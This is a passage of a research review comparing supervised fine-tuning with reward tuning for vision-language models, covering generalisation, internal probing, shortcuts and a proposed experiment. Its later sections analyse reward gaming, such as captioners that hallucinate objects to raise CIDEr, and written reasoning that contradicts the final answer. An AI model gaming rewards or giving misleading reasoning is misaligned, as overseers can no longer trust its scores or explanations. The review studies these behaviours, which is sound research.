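SFT's success with better data is limited evidence against reward tuning, because in both *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the most useful answers came from a model that had already undergone reward tuning. These studies show that SFT can transfer what a model learned through reward tuning, but not that a model could have learned it through SFT alone.

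Chaudhry removed that advantage with rejection sampling, which takes the SFT targets from the starting model's own correct answers. In the text-only counting problems, the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to filter and transform a range of integers and report a result such as the count or median. In this comparison, rejection sampling and GRPO used the same 100 questions of mixed difficulty and sampled 19,200 answers each.

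Two further runs used GRPO with a different reward. In one, each answer had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content. This isolates the effect of running GRPO with no useful information in the score. In the other, any answer earned the reward if it finished within the length limit and clearly stated a final result, even a wrong one. This isolates the benefit of learning to finish and present an answer. The accuracies in per cent were:

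| Training | New problems, sampled answers | Harder OOD problems, sampled answers | New problems, most likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.5 | 17.3 | 67.3 |
| GRPO, random reward | 33.6 | 14.0 | 47.7 |
| SFT on its own correct answers | 54.4 | 23.5 | 69.6 |
| GRPO, format reward | 60.3 | 26.4 | 63.7 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 77.1 | 31.1 | 78.8 |

The first two columns average over eight randomly sampled answers to each problem. The last column shows Chaudhry's main measure, for which the model always chose its most likely next token.

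The random reward made the model worse, so GRPO's success here depends on what the score measures. The format reward improved sampled answers more than SFT on correct answers did, although it didn't depend on whether an answer was correct. SFT's 12-point gain on that measure could therefore be entirely due to better formatting. But when the model chose its most likely tokens, the format reward lowered accuracy by 3.6 points while the correctness reward raised it by 11.5, so formatting can't explain the correctness reward's gain. Each control was a single run, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

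The starting model scored 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training task. Training on counting problems raised the score to 92.7% with a reward for correct answers and to 93.2% with a reward for format alone. The apparent transfer to school mathematics therefore did not require rewarding correct answers. Comparisons that test transfer with a fixed answer format need a control trained with only a format reward.

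GRPO's remaining advantage was largest on hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of them when it always chose the most likely next token. GRPO on the mixed questions raised this to 58%, while no model trained by single-round rejection sampling exceeded 30%. Yet the starting model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO models did. GRPO mostly turned occasional successes into reliable ones, much as reward tuning did for image captions in Pinto and colleagues' experiment.

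The training data may have put SFT at a disadvantage. Because rejection sampling kept every correct answer, easy questions dominated, and only 595 of the 7,961 training answers came from hard questions. Chaudhry suggests that limiting the number of answers per question might narrow the gap. In other text-only studies that Chaudhry cites, training on correct answers came close to GRPO when researchers drew fresh answers from the current model at every round. Chaudhry's experiment is good evidence that one batch of correct answers from the starting model isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out other supervised methods.

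The limit on answer length makes the OOD scores harder to use. In an exploratory test with the limit doubled, among models trained on the smaller set of 73 questions, GRPO led rejection sampling by 11.5 points on the harder problems (95% interval 6 to 17), even though it still hit the limit on 11% to 31% of problems. This makes a real OOD advantage likely on this task, though Chaudhry added the test after seeing the main results.

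### How much of this applies to images

Better data can remove most of SFT's disadvantage when the test changes the instruction or requires more reasoning. Reward tuning still has the advantage when no one can supply good answers, because it can find and reinforce them. This should matter for VLMs too, particularly on tasks such as robot control, where a demonstration may not show how to recover from the model's own mistakes.

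The findings about prompts should also carry over fairly well to VLMs. Chu and colleagues' image experiments introduced the new card values and the new names for directions through the text of the prompt. A VLM trained with one fixed rule can learn to ignore it, just as a text-only model can. Reasoning text probably matters for the questions in LISA, where the GRPO models reasoned before they answered and the SFT models did not.

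A prompt can specify that a king now counts as 13, but it can't teach the model to recognise a king in an unfamiliar drawing. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models four puzzles both as images and as typed symbols. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, did much better with the typed version on most of them, often succeeding three to four times as frequently. On a matchstick puzzle, all the models tested did better with images. A training method that improves reasoning over typed symbols may therefore leave a VLM's main weakness unchanged.

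*VisGym* also extends the argument about SFT data to images. Its 17 tasks include mazes seen from inside and objects that move by an unknown amount for a given command. Wang and colleagues found that models failed to learn from standard demonstrations when part of the scene was hidden or the effect of an action was unknown. Demonstrations that began with exploration to reveal the missing information produced consistent gains. A demonstration without mistakes can still be poor training data if its maker knew something the model cannot see.

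## What changes inside the model

A VLM can get better at a visual task by extracting more from the image or by making better use of what it already extracts. Test scores don't distinguish between the two, so several groups have looked inside models after SFT and reward tuning. Their findings appear to conflict. One group found improvements in the part that processes the image, while others found them mainly in the layers that also process text.

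### The parts of a VLM and ways to study them

The vision encoder divides an image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A connector, usually a small network, converts these lists into image tokens, which the language model's layers process together with text tokens. Qwen2.5-VL has 36 language layers in its 3-billion-parameter version and 28 in its 7-billion-parameter version.

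In each layer, a token gathers information from earlier tokens through attention. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik),

where s_ij is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to the image means less to the text.

One way to study a change is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact from a layer's output while the VLM stays fixed. If a probe can predict the number of holes in a game map, the layer's output must carry that information. But the VLM may not use it, and a probe may fail even when the information is there.

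Researchers can also copy layers from a reward-tuned model into an SFT model. If the SFT model gains an ability, those layers are enough to produce the gain in that model. A failed swap is weaker evidence, because layers trained separately may not work together. Researchers can freeze the layers during training to test whether changing them is necessary for the gain.

A large attention weight on a token doesn't guarantee that the token has a large influence on the answer, because its influence also depends on the information it carries. If altering attention improves the answers, attention can affect them, but training may have improved them in another way.

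### Better encoders after preference training

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, found that the vision encoder itself improves. Their main experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] ),

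where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the preference counts. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The 20,000 pairs came from an existing dataset, so the model never sampled answers during training. This is offline preference training, which lacks the on-policy data that may explain why reward tuning forgets less.

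Both DPO and SFT updated the whole model, including the encoder, but SFT used only the better answers. Song and colleagues then detached the image-processing parts and probed them. For a VLM with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the probe classified 50.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly after DPO and 48.5% after SFT. A second probe, which labelled the contents of each image patch, scored 30.9% after DPO and 30.2% after SFT. With more training data, the ImageNet score improved after DPO but not after SFT. This suggests that DPO improved the encoder, rather than just damaging it less than SFT did.

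They also froze the trained encoders and connected each to a new language model. With one 400-million-parameter encoder, the average score over 16 benchmarks was 52.4 for the original, 54.6 for the SFT version and 55.6 for the DPO version. Both trained versions had first been trained on about 3 million supervised examples, so most of the improvement did not depend on preference training.

DPO also beat SFT on MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% after DPO and 34.7% after SFT. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data overlap with the subjects in MMLU, but both methods trained on the same questions. The 12-point gap must come from the language side of the model, and its cause could also have contributed to the gap on image benchmarks.

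A later version of the paper adds a comparison with GRPO, which does use on-policy data. After 1,500 steps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with code that updates the encoder, the ImageNet probe scored 53.9% after GRPO and 52.0% after SFT. The patch-labelling probe scored 35.5% after GRPO and 33.7% after SFT. There is no score for the starting model, so GRPO may have improved the encoder, or it may have left it unchanged while SFT made it worse.

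Another comparison shows why benchmark scores are poor evidence about the encoder. Song and colleagues compared an SFT model with an older VLM tuned with PPO, and they list the PPO code as leaving the encoder frozen. The PPO model led by 3.2 points on reading text and charts, its largest lead in any category. If the encoder was frozen, it could not have caused that lead.

### Better use of the same image

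Zhang and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-VL-3B through 150 steps of GRPO in four environments. The agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes in FrozenLake, combines card values to reach 12 in EzPoints, solves box-pushing puzzles in Sokoban, and searches for objects in simulated rooms. The reward depended on success at the task, but the researchers also asked the model separate questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contained. Reward tuning raised accuracy on these questions by up to about 11 points, while SFT on expert actions did not improve it.

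Probes were trained to answer the same questions from three places in the model. In FrozenLake, the encoder probe's score stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% throughout training, while the score of a probe at layer 17, halfway through the language layers, rose from 80.6% to 91.7%. In Sokoban, the encoder probe's score stayed between 20.7% and 23.6%, while the layer 17 probe's score rose from 47.9% to 63.6%.

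Flat probe accuracy at the encoder doesn't show that the encoder stayed the same, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Even before training, the probe predicted the number of holes more accurately from layer 17 than from the encoder. The language layers receive the image only through the encoder, so its output must have contained the information in a form the probe couldn't easily use.

The starting model answered 28.9% of the FrozenLake questions correctly, while the layer 17 probe reached 80.6%. Only the probe had been trained on these questions, so the comparison favours it. Still, much of the information was available inside the model before it could give the right answer.

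Zhang and colleagues suspected that the model was paying too little attention to the image. They measured the average attention that each image token receives, relative to the average for all tokens. Reward tuning raised this from 0.340 to 0.358, a small but steady increase. To test its effect, they added a fixed number λ to the attention scores of image tokens in the later half of the language layers, without training the model. If λ is 0.5, each image token's weight rises by 65% relative to that of any text token. The accuracies on the image questions, in per cent, were:

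| Change to the starting model | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Object search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 82.2 | 25.0 | 78.8 |
| More attention to image tokens | 33.9 | 83.3 | 27.9 | 80.5 |
| More attention to text tokens | 23.3 | 77.8 | 24.3 | 78.8 |

The pattern supports the idea that attention to the image matters, but most of the gains are small. The percentages fit test sets of 180 images for EzPoints and 140 for Sokoban. If those sizes are right, the gains are two images in EzPoints and four in Sokoban. The extra attention also helped models that had already gone through reward tuning, by 3.9 to 7.8 points in FrozenLake. Reward tuning had evidently left room to gain from more attention to the image, and attention is probably only part of how it improved the answers.

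### Swapping and freezing language layers

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, examined three families of models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each with one version after SFT and another after further reward tuning. They scored three abilities. The vision score is the share of questions the model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly when a black image replaced it. The score for the link between vision and reasoning is the share of mathematics problems it solved both from the image and from a written description. The last score is the share of text-only mathematics problems it solved. Each cell gives the percentage after SFT, then after reward tuning.

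| Model family | Vision | Link between vision and reasoning | Text-only mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Only the link improved in all three model families. The vision score fell in two, but those models didn't necessarily extract less information from the images. If a model gets better at guessing without the image, fewer of its correct answers count towards the score.

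Li and colleagues then divided the 28 language layers into early, middle and late thirds. In the starting model, simple recognition depended mainly on early layers, counting and reading text on early and middle layers, and mathematical reasoning on late layers. When they copied the middle and late thirds from a reward-tuned model into its SFT version, the link score rose by 3 to 5 points and the text-only mathematics score by 1 to 4. No other combination improved both scores in every family.

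Their results don't locate the useful changes precisely enough to support their conclusion that these are in the middle and late layers. Copying the early and middle thirds of the layers raised the link score by 2 to 8 points. In MMR1, copying only the early third raised the link score by 10 points and the mathematics score by 19, putting both well above the scores of the fully reward-tuned model.

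The freezing experiment is also weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The paper reports that freezing the late layers during reward tuning removes the gains, but text-only mathematics still rose from 26% to 34% with those layers frozen, the same as with ordinary reward tuning. The link score rose from 21% to 27%, compared with 29% for ordinary reward tuning. The experiment shows more clearly that the early layers didn't need to change, since freezing them gave slightly better results on all three abilities than updating everything.

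### Why a final-answer reward can neglect perception

Suppose a model samples four answers to a question about a picture of a graph, a set of dots joined by lines. Answer A reads the graph correctly and solves the problem. Answer B reads it correctly but makes a reasoning mistake, while C and D misread it and fail. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage:

| Answer | Final-answer reward only | Advantage | Half the reward for reading correctly | Advantage |
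|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads correctly, solves | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| B: reads correctly, reasons badly | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| C and D: misread | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.90 |

If the reward depends only on the final answer, training discourages B's correct reading as much as C's misreading. Training still favors correct reading on average because of answer A, but the signal is noisy. If all four answers are wrong, the model learns nothing about which ones read the graph correctly. Scoring the reading separately fixes this, but it also slightly encourages B's bad reasoning.

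*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with images of Sudoku puzzles and of graphs whose connected dots must be given different colours. The model had to write down the grid or the graph's connections before solving the problem, so the researchers could check exactly whether it had read the image correctly. They could test its reasoning separately by giving it the correct grid or connections.

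Both kinds of training improved reasoning much more than perception, but for different reasons. With SFT on Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B gained 43.6 points in reasoning and 9.8 in perception. Only about 2.5% of the target tokens described the puzzle, so errors in reading it had little effect on the loss. When Wu and colleagues gave those tokens more weight, the share of problems solved from start to finish rose by 10 to 14 points across two models and both tasks. This supports the suspicion that Chu and colleagues' model read cards poorly after SFT because few target tokens named them.

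The same remedy, giving half the weight to perception tokens, made reward tuning worse. On graph colouring, it cut Qwen's perception accuracy from 22.6% to 2.2%. Giving those tokens more weight will not help if their training signal is noisy. Adding a reward for correct perception worked better in most settings and raised the share of problems solved by up to 6 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also report that the final-answer reward correlated more strongly with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct perception (0.34 to 0.43). The reasoning figures may be inflated because the researchers judged the reasoning against the model's own reading. A misread Sudoku may have no valid solution, so a perception error can also make the reasoning count as wrong. The improvement from the added reward is better evidence.

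In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same imbalance on 17 ordinary benchmarks. To see how many of a model's errors better perception could fix, they gave the model image descriptions written by stronger models. To see how many better reasoning could fix, they had the stronger models answer from the original model's own descriptions. Reward tuning produced smaller gains on benchmarks where better descriptions would have fixed more errors, and larger gains where better reasoning accounted for a larger share of the fixable errors. The two measures partly overlap, because a description can include some of the reasoning.

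The type of benchmark doesn't determine which ability a model lacks. On MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, better perception would have fixed more errors than better reasoning for all four models tested. On MME, a broad test of vision-language models, this was also true of Gemma-3-27B, but better reasoning would have fixed more errors for two Qwen models.

Yang and colleagues point out that a reward affects attention to the image only indirectly, through the probabilities of the output tokens. This is also true of SFT, so it can't explain a difference between the two methods, but it does suggest that a perception reward won't always be enough. When they gave such a reward more weight in an existing method, the gains did not become reliably larger on benchmarks with more perception errors. Training the model to match the attention patterns of its weaker answers to that of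 the best answer in their group improved results on all seven benchmarks they tried.

### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement may come from different baselines. Song and colleagues compared encoders after GRPO and after SFT, while Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder during GRPO with its starting state. Both results would follow if GRPO leaves the encoder roughly as it was and SFT makes it slightly worse. That would also fit the evidence that reward tuning keeps a model closer to its starting state. Li and colleagues swapped language layers, so their results provide little evidence about the encoder.

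The DPO result is harder to explain this way, because the encoder improved as the number of preference pairs grew. DPO may teach vision more directly than a final-answer reward does. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, both answers mention a window's curtains, but the better one describes a floral pattern and the worse one calls them white. The model has to use a visual detail to separate the two. A reward for success in a game doesn't indicate which part of the image mattered.

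The training task probably also matters. Song and colleagues' GRPO code was built for bounding boxes, where the reward can directly measure how well the model locates an object. It is also crucial whether the encoder can change during training, because a frozen encoder would produce flat probe results. The small fluctuations that Zhang and colleagues measured could then come from randomness in training the probes. The best-supported conclusion is that reward tuning can improve how the language layers use an image. It remains uncertain whether on-policy reward tuning also improves the encoder.

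### Using the image and learning the task goal

A model that makes better use of the image is not answering from the text alone, but it can still rely on shortcuts in the image, such as identifying a crane by the water around it. More attention to image tokens could strengthen that shortcut as easily as it strengthens attention to the bird.

Zhang and colleagues' questions provide somewhat better evidence. The FrozenLake reward did not depend on counting holes, yet the model became better at counting them, and an agent has to know where they are to cross safely. Reward tuning seems to have made information useful for the goal easier to use. However, the test images came from the same game. If every hole had the same blue edge, the model might have learned to look for blue edges and would fail when the colour changed.

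Li and colleagues' link score has a similar limit. A model that solves a problem from both an image and its description is probably not relying on a quirk of the pixels, but the description can also preserve a shortcut, for example by mentioning that the bird is standing in water.

If reward tuning mainly changes the language layers, the model's success on unfamiliar images will also depend on what its vision encoder learned in pretraining. For example, a model that has learned to ignore water in the background of bird photos may still fail to recognise a drawing of a bird.

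## Shortcuts and reward gaming

Better use of the image doesn't help if the model relies on the wrong part of it, such as the water in the crane photographs. A reward for correct answers may do nothing to discourage this.

### What the training data leave open

Suppose model g follows the task goal, model s follows a shortcut, and both give the same answer to every training input. Then r(x, g(x)) = r(x, s(x)) for every training input x, so their expected rewards J(g) and J(s) are equal. Their SFT losses are also equal if they give the target answers the same probabilities. Which one a trained model resembles then depends on other factors, such as what the starting model already does and which rule is easier to learn.

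The classic demonstration predates reward-tuned VLMs. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level because they had learned to go where coins had been. These agents learned entirely from trial and error, so practice and a reward for success are not enough to teach the intended goal.

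A few training examples that contradict the shortcut can help, but GRPO may learn little from them. Suppose 2 in 100 crane photographs show no water, and the model answers "crane" on those two only 1% of the time. With eight sampled answers per photograph, GRPO learns from one of the two only about once every six or seven passes through the data, while SFT makes large updates from both in every pass.

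Filtering out hard examples helped Lu and colleagues' models on drawings, but it could also remove photographs that contradict a shortcut, since these are hard for a model that relies on it. Keeping them won't necessarily help SFT, though, because the model could memorise the two exceptions and still apply the water rule to everything else.

### Misleading text

A VLM can use text in the prompt as a shortcut because the text can contain the answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five models that other groups had reward-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mostly with questions about counting and spatial relations. For example, before asking how many chairs a picture shows, they might add a false caption that gives the number as five. In another test, they wrote a false opening to the model's reasoning and had the model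 continue it.

Both changes lowered accuracy substantially, though much less in some models than in others. An uninformative caption ("This is an image.") had little effect and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop.

The researchers also tested grounding with 9,602 phrases from RefCOCOg, a dataset related to RefCOCO. The false text put the object on the wrong side of the image. The table gives results for the starting model and four of the reward-tuned models. A box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, and losses are relative to each model's average IoU without false text.

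| Model | Correct boxes without false text (%) | IoU lost with a false caption (%) | IoU lost with false reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (start) | 86.4 | 6 | Not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | 86.1 | 6 | 22 |
| Vision-R1 | 62.4 | 13 | 11 |
| SpaceR | 75.6 | 39 | 80 |
| Video-R1 | 49.7 | 52 | 19 |

When given a false caption, VLAA-Thinker lost no more performance than the starting model, while Video-R1 lost almost nine times as much. Video-R1's boxes moved in the false direction for 70% of phrases. Random movement would produce that result for about half of phrases at most, so the caption influenced where the model placed its boxes.

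These results don't show that reward tuning causes the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested the starting model but no SFT model trained on the same data, and four of the five reward-tuned models were also trained with SFT. Even without false text, three of the four models in the table were much worse at grounding than the starting model, so their tuning on other tasks had damaged this skill. Further tuning can also make a model less sensitive to false text. A false caption reduced InternVL3-8B's IoU by 20%, but it reduced the IoU of a version that another group had fine-tuned for spatial reasoning by only 2%.

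The researchers' own training runs are more informative. They tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on spatial and counting questions, with a reward for correct answers and a small bonus for format. Accuracy rose during training, even on questions with misleading text. But it was still much lower with false captions than on ordinary questions, unless the training data also included captions. When the researchers added a mixture of true and false captions and reasoning, accuracy with false captions came close to normal, but accuracy with false reasoning stayed lower. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between training datasets.

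### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Even as accuracy rose in these runs, the model's written reasoning agreed with its final answer less often. In one example from the paper, a model reasons at length that a room has one curtain, then chooses two, the correct answer. This response earns the full reward if only the final answer is scored.

To measure such mismatches, the researchers had another language model judge whether each answer followed from the reasoning. They compared its judgments with people's on 600 responses from two of the reward-tuned models. The human majority found 70.8% of the responses consistent, and the judge agreed with the majority 91.8% of the time. Two-thirds of these responses began with false reasoning that the researchers had supplied, so the 29.2% that were inconsistent is not the error rate in normal use.

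A model's reasoning can also contradict its answer when the model isn't taking a shortcut. SpaceR was given a false opening that described some yellow apples as being at the top of a picture. It repeated the claim in its reasoning but correctly answered "bottom right", so it may have ignored the false text and used the image. The models that best resisted misleading text were the ones whose answers were least consistent with their reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of which cue a model used.

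A model can also follow a false caption because it misinterprets the task. When researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model, that an image contained zero bananas, it correctly counted four in its reasoning. It then treated the question as a logic puzzle whose premise it had to accept, and answered zero.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving the reward only when the reasoning and the answer agreed. This kept the two aligned, but it created a new shortcut when the training data also included true and false captions. A model could copy a true caption and get the right answer with consistent reasoning, without looking at the image. Training collapsed onto strategies of this kind.

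### Answers that don't depend on the video

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tracks a shortcut as it forms during training. Xu used GRPO to tune Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about videos. At intervals, Xu asked the model questions from a separate out-of-distribution set twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order. The score is the share of answers that stay the same. Xu assumes that shuffling should change the correct answer, so a high score is meant to show that the model isn't using the video.

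When the reward covered only correct answers and format, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for about 16 training steps, then rose to about 0.91 within roughly a dozen steps. A second run with a different seed followed almost the same curve.

Xu then subtracted a penalty whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling. The "reward strength" in the paper's subtitle is the weight of this penalty, λ, not the size of the reward for correct answers. With λ = 1, the shortcut formed and then partly reversed, as the score peaked at about 0.89 and later fell to 0.67. With λ = 2, training suppressed the shortcut earlier, and the score settled at 0.48.

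The timing of the penalty also mattered. In separate runs, Xu added the penalty with λ = 1 for 50 steps at different points in the unpenalised run. The score fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the sharp rise, but stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88 when it began after the shortcut was established.

The score may not be a good measure of how well a model uses the video. Shuffling the frames leaves each one intact, so a question about the colour of a car has the same answer in any order, and a model that uses the video well should give the same answer each time. If the test contains many such questions, a high score partly reflects competence.

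The penalty has the same weakness, with worse consequences. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 point, and a wrong one earns 0.1. With λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0. So if the order of the frames doesn't affect the correct answer, the model earns more points by answering incorrectly.

The published results suggest that this happened. The last two columns are differences between the other columns, and all figures are percentages of the questions.

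| Penalty weight λ | Answer unchanged | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct but changed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 | 18 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 | 39 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 | 45 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that were correct and unchanged fell by 40 points. Only 13 of those points went to correct answers that depended on frame order, which the penalty was meant to encourage. The other 27 went to wrong answers. Xu attributes the fall in accuracy to the loss of the shortcut's advantage, but a penalty that favours some wrong answers would also lower accuracy. The study used one model and included no SFT comparison, so it can't show whether the shortcut is specific to reward tuning.

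### A reward that missed the intention

Xu's penalty is an example of reward gaming, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a difference between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. Pinto and colleagues warned that this could happen in vision models, and it had already happened in image captioning.

An object hallucination is an object that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. Researchers measure it with two rates, which *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) defines as

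CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned,

CHAIR_s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences.

If two one-sentence captions mention five objects between them and one of the objects isn't there, CHAIR_i is 20% and CHAIR_s is 50%.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) analysed captioning models on COCO photographs and found that between 5.5% and 13.1% of the objects in their captions were hallucinated. Developers had trained many of these models on human captions and then tuned them to increase CIDEr, using a version of REINFORCE called self-critical training. The paper found that this second stage raised CIDEr but also increased hallucination. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) reports the same pattern.

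The likely reason is that CIDEr compares a caption only with human captions, not with the image. If people who describe kitchens often mention a sink, a model can raise its average score by mentioning one whenever it recognises a kitchen, even though some of the images won't show a sink. So the CIDEr gain that Pinto and colleagues achieved doesn't establish that their captions became more accurate.

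In this direct comparison of supervised training with reward tuning, the supervised models did better. However, they were much older and smaller than current VLMs, and the result depends on the reward. A reward that subtracted points for absent objects might well have reversed it.

### Supervised robots take shortcuts too

Robots trained on demonstrations provide some of the clearest evidence that supervised training also teaches shortcuts. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three robot models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. In many LIBERO scenes, the demonstrations show only a few of the possible tasks, so a model can often infer the task from the scene without using the instruction.

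When the instruction was removed altogether, average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. Doing the familiar task is a reasonable guess when there is no instruction, so these results alone don't prove that the robots would ignore one. They do show how much the robots can infer about the task from the scene. In the one group of tasks where the scene was always the same and only the instruction identified the goal, no model succeeded more than about 10% of the time without it.

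The stronger test gave the robots a different, feasible task in a familiar scene:

| Model | Completed the task in the instruction (%) | Completed the training task instead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects or long sequences of actions, so a low score in the first column could reflect a lack of skill. That explains the second column less well, because there the robots were competently doing something nobody had asked for. In one group of tasks, removing the object that the robot had trained on raised average success with the new instructions from 20% to 40%. The robots could do more of these tasks than their earlier scores suggested, but the familiar object had distracted them.

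Fang and colleagues did not test a reward-tuned robot. Reward tuning would not automatically fix the problem, because a robot that always gets the same task in a familiar scene can earn the full reward while ignoring the instruction. This may be why PPO on familiar instructions and scenes barely changed π0.5's scores on altered tasks in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. Training the robot on several tasks in the same scene should work better, because then the instruction determines which action earns the reward. Demonstrating several tasks in the same scene should also help SFT.

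### Rewards that check perception

Another remedy is to reward the model for reading the image correctly as well as for its answer. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had the model describe the image before reasoning and answering. The same model then tried to answer the question from the description alone. If it succeeded, the description earned its own reward. GRPO computed separate advantages for the two rewards, so a good description could earn credit even when the first answer was wrong.

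They trained three VLMs on about 47,000 questions, with and without the extra reward. One of their tests, ViLP, contains questions whose obvious answer from general knowledge can be wrong for the image. The scores in per cent were:

| Model | Start | Answer reward only | With description reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.1 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 |

The description reward added about 1 point for each model. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reward tuning, which apparently made the models rely less on general knowledge even though the reward didn't check whether they used the image. This is some of the better evidence for reward tuning, though learning the answer format could also have contributed to the improvement.

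Li and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly but wrote a description from which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not work out the answer. They call this the language shortcut rate and report that the description reward lowered it. But the paper's averages don't match its scores for the seven benchmarks. The simple averages of those scores are 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 8.7% in both cases for the larger one. The measure is also imperfect because a model can look carefully at an image and still leave something out of its description.

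A model can also game the description reward, which checks whether a description leads to the right answer, not whether it is true. A model that guesses "crane" from the water can write that the picture shows a crane, and the second attempt will succeed. Wu and colleagues instead checked descriptions of Sudoku grids against known facts about the images. This is safer but requires images whose contents are recorded exactly.

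### The same shortcut under both methods

The recent studies of misleading text, shuffled videos and description rewards lack an SFT model trained on the same data, and the robot study lacks a reward-tuned model. None of them can show whether reward tuning reduces shortcut use compared with SFT.

Chu and colleagues' card game comes closer, because counting every picture card as 10 is a shortcut that worked throughout training. PPO did better than SFT when the values changed, but success only indirectly measures whether a model relies on the shortcut. A model can fail because it still counts a king as 10, misreads the card or can't find the equation.

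*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* uses a "fake" test that accepts only answers that follow the old rule. This test can separate the first cause from the others. Running it on SFT and reward-tuned VLMs that are equally accurate under the training rule would directly measure how much they differ in shortcut use.

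## How to test whether the model has learned the task goal

Published comparisons of SFT and reward tuning control for one or two of the rival explanations at a time. The experiment proposed below would control for all of them together, but its predictions are untested. It would train one VLM in eight ways to name objects in photographs, then test it on pictures in which the object and a shortcut lead to different answers.

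### The task and the images

The photograph experiment by Lu and colleagues is a good base because hard examples did far more damage there than in grounding, which leaves a large effect to explain. The proposed test would use the same 100 ImageNet classes with 100 photographs each, and every arm would start from the same checkpoint after a short round of SFT on 400 other examples.

The test changes how the model answers and how its answers are scored. In every arm, the model answers with only a name, so written reasoning can't explain a difference between arms. The scoring program accepts any name on a list drawn up before training, such as "sofa" or "couch", whereas Lu and colleagues accepted only the exact label. If only one name counted as right, SFT on the model's own correct answers would use the same target words as ordinary SFT.

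Eighty classes keep their original photographs. They should come from the 200 classes that ImageNet-R covers, so that its drawings and paintings can serve as the main OOD test. For the other 20 classes, the researchers cut out each object and paste it onto a new background. These classes form ten pairs, and each class has its own background, such as water for cranes and grass for quails.

The training set has two versions. In the tied version, 90% of the pictures in these classes show the class's own background and 10% show its partner's. In the shuffled version, the split is 50/50, so the model can't use the background to tell which of the two birds is in the picture.

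*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives some support for the 90% figure. It trained agents with RL while varying how often a cue in the prompt accompanied a task. The agents learned to use the cue as a shortcut when it accompanied the task in at least 80% of examples, but mostly did not at 70% or below. The threshold may be different for images, so a few extra runs should use 70% and 100%.

In the 100% runs, the model trains only on cranes in water, so if it still recognises a crane on grass, that ability came from pretraining. It can learn the goal from training only in the 90% runs, because they include exceptions.

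### The eight arms

| Arm | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Tuned SFT | Whether SFT lost because of poor settings |
| SFT stopped at the RL model's ID accuracy | Whether the RL model has just fitted the photographs less |
| SFT matched to the RL model's KL divergence | Whether closeness to the starting model is enough |
| SFT without hard photographs | Whether skipping hard examples is enough |
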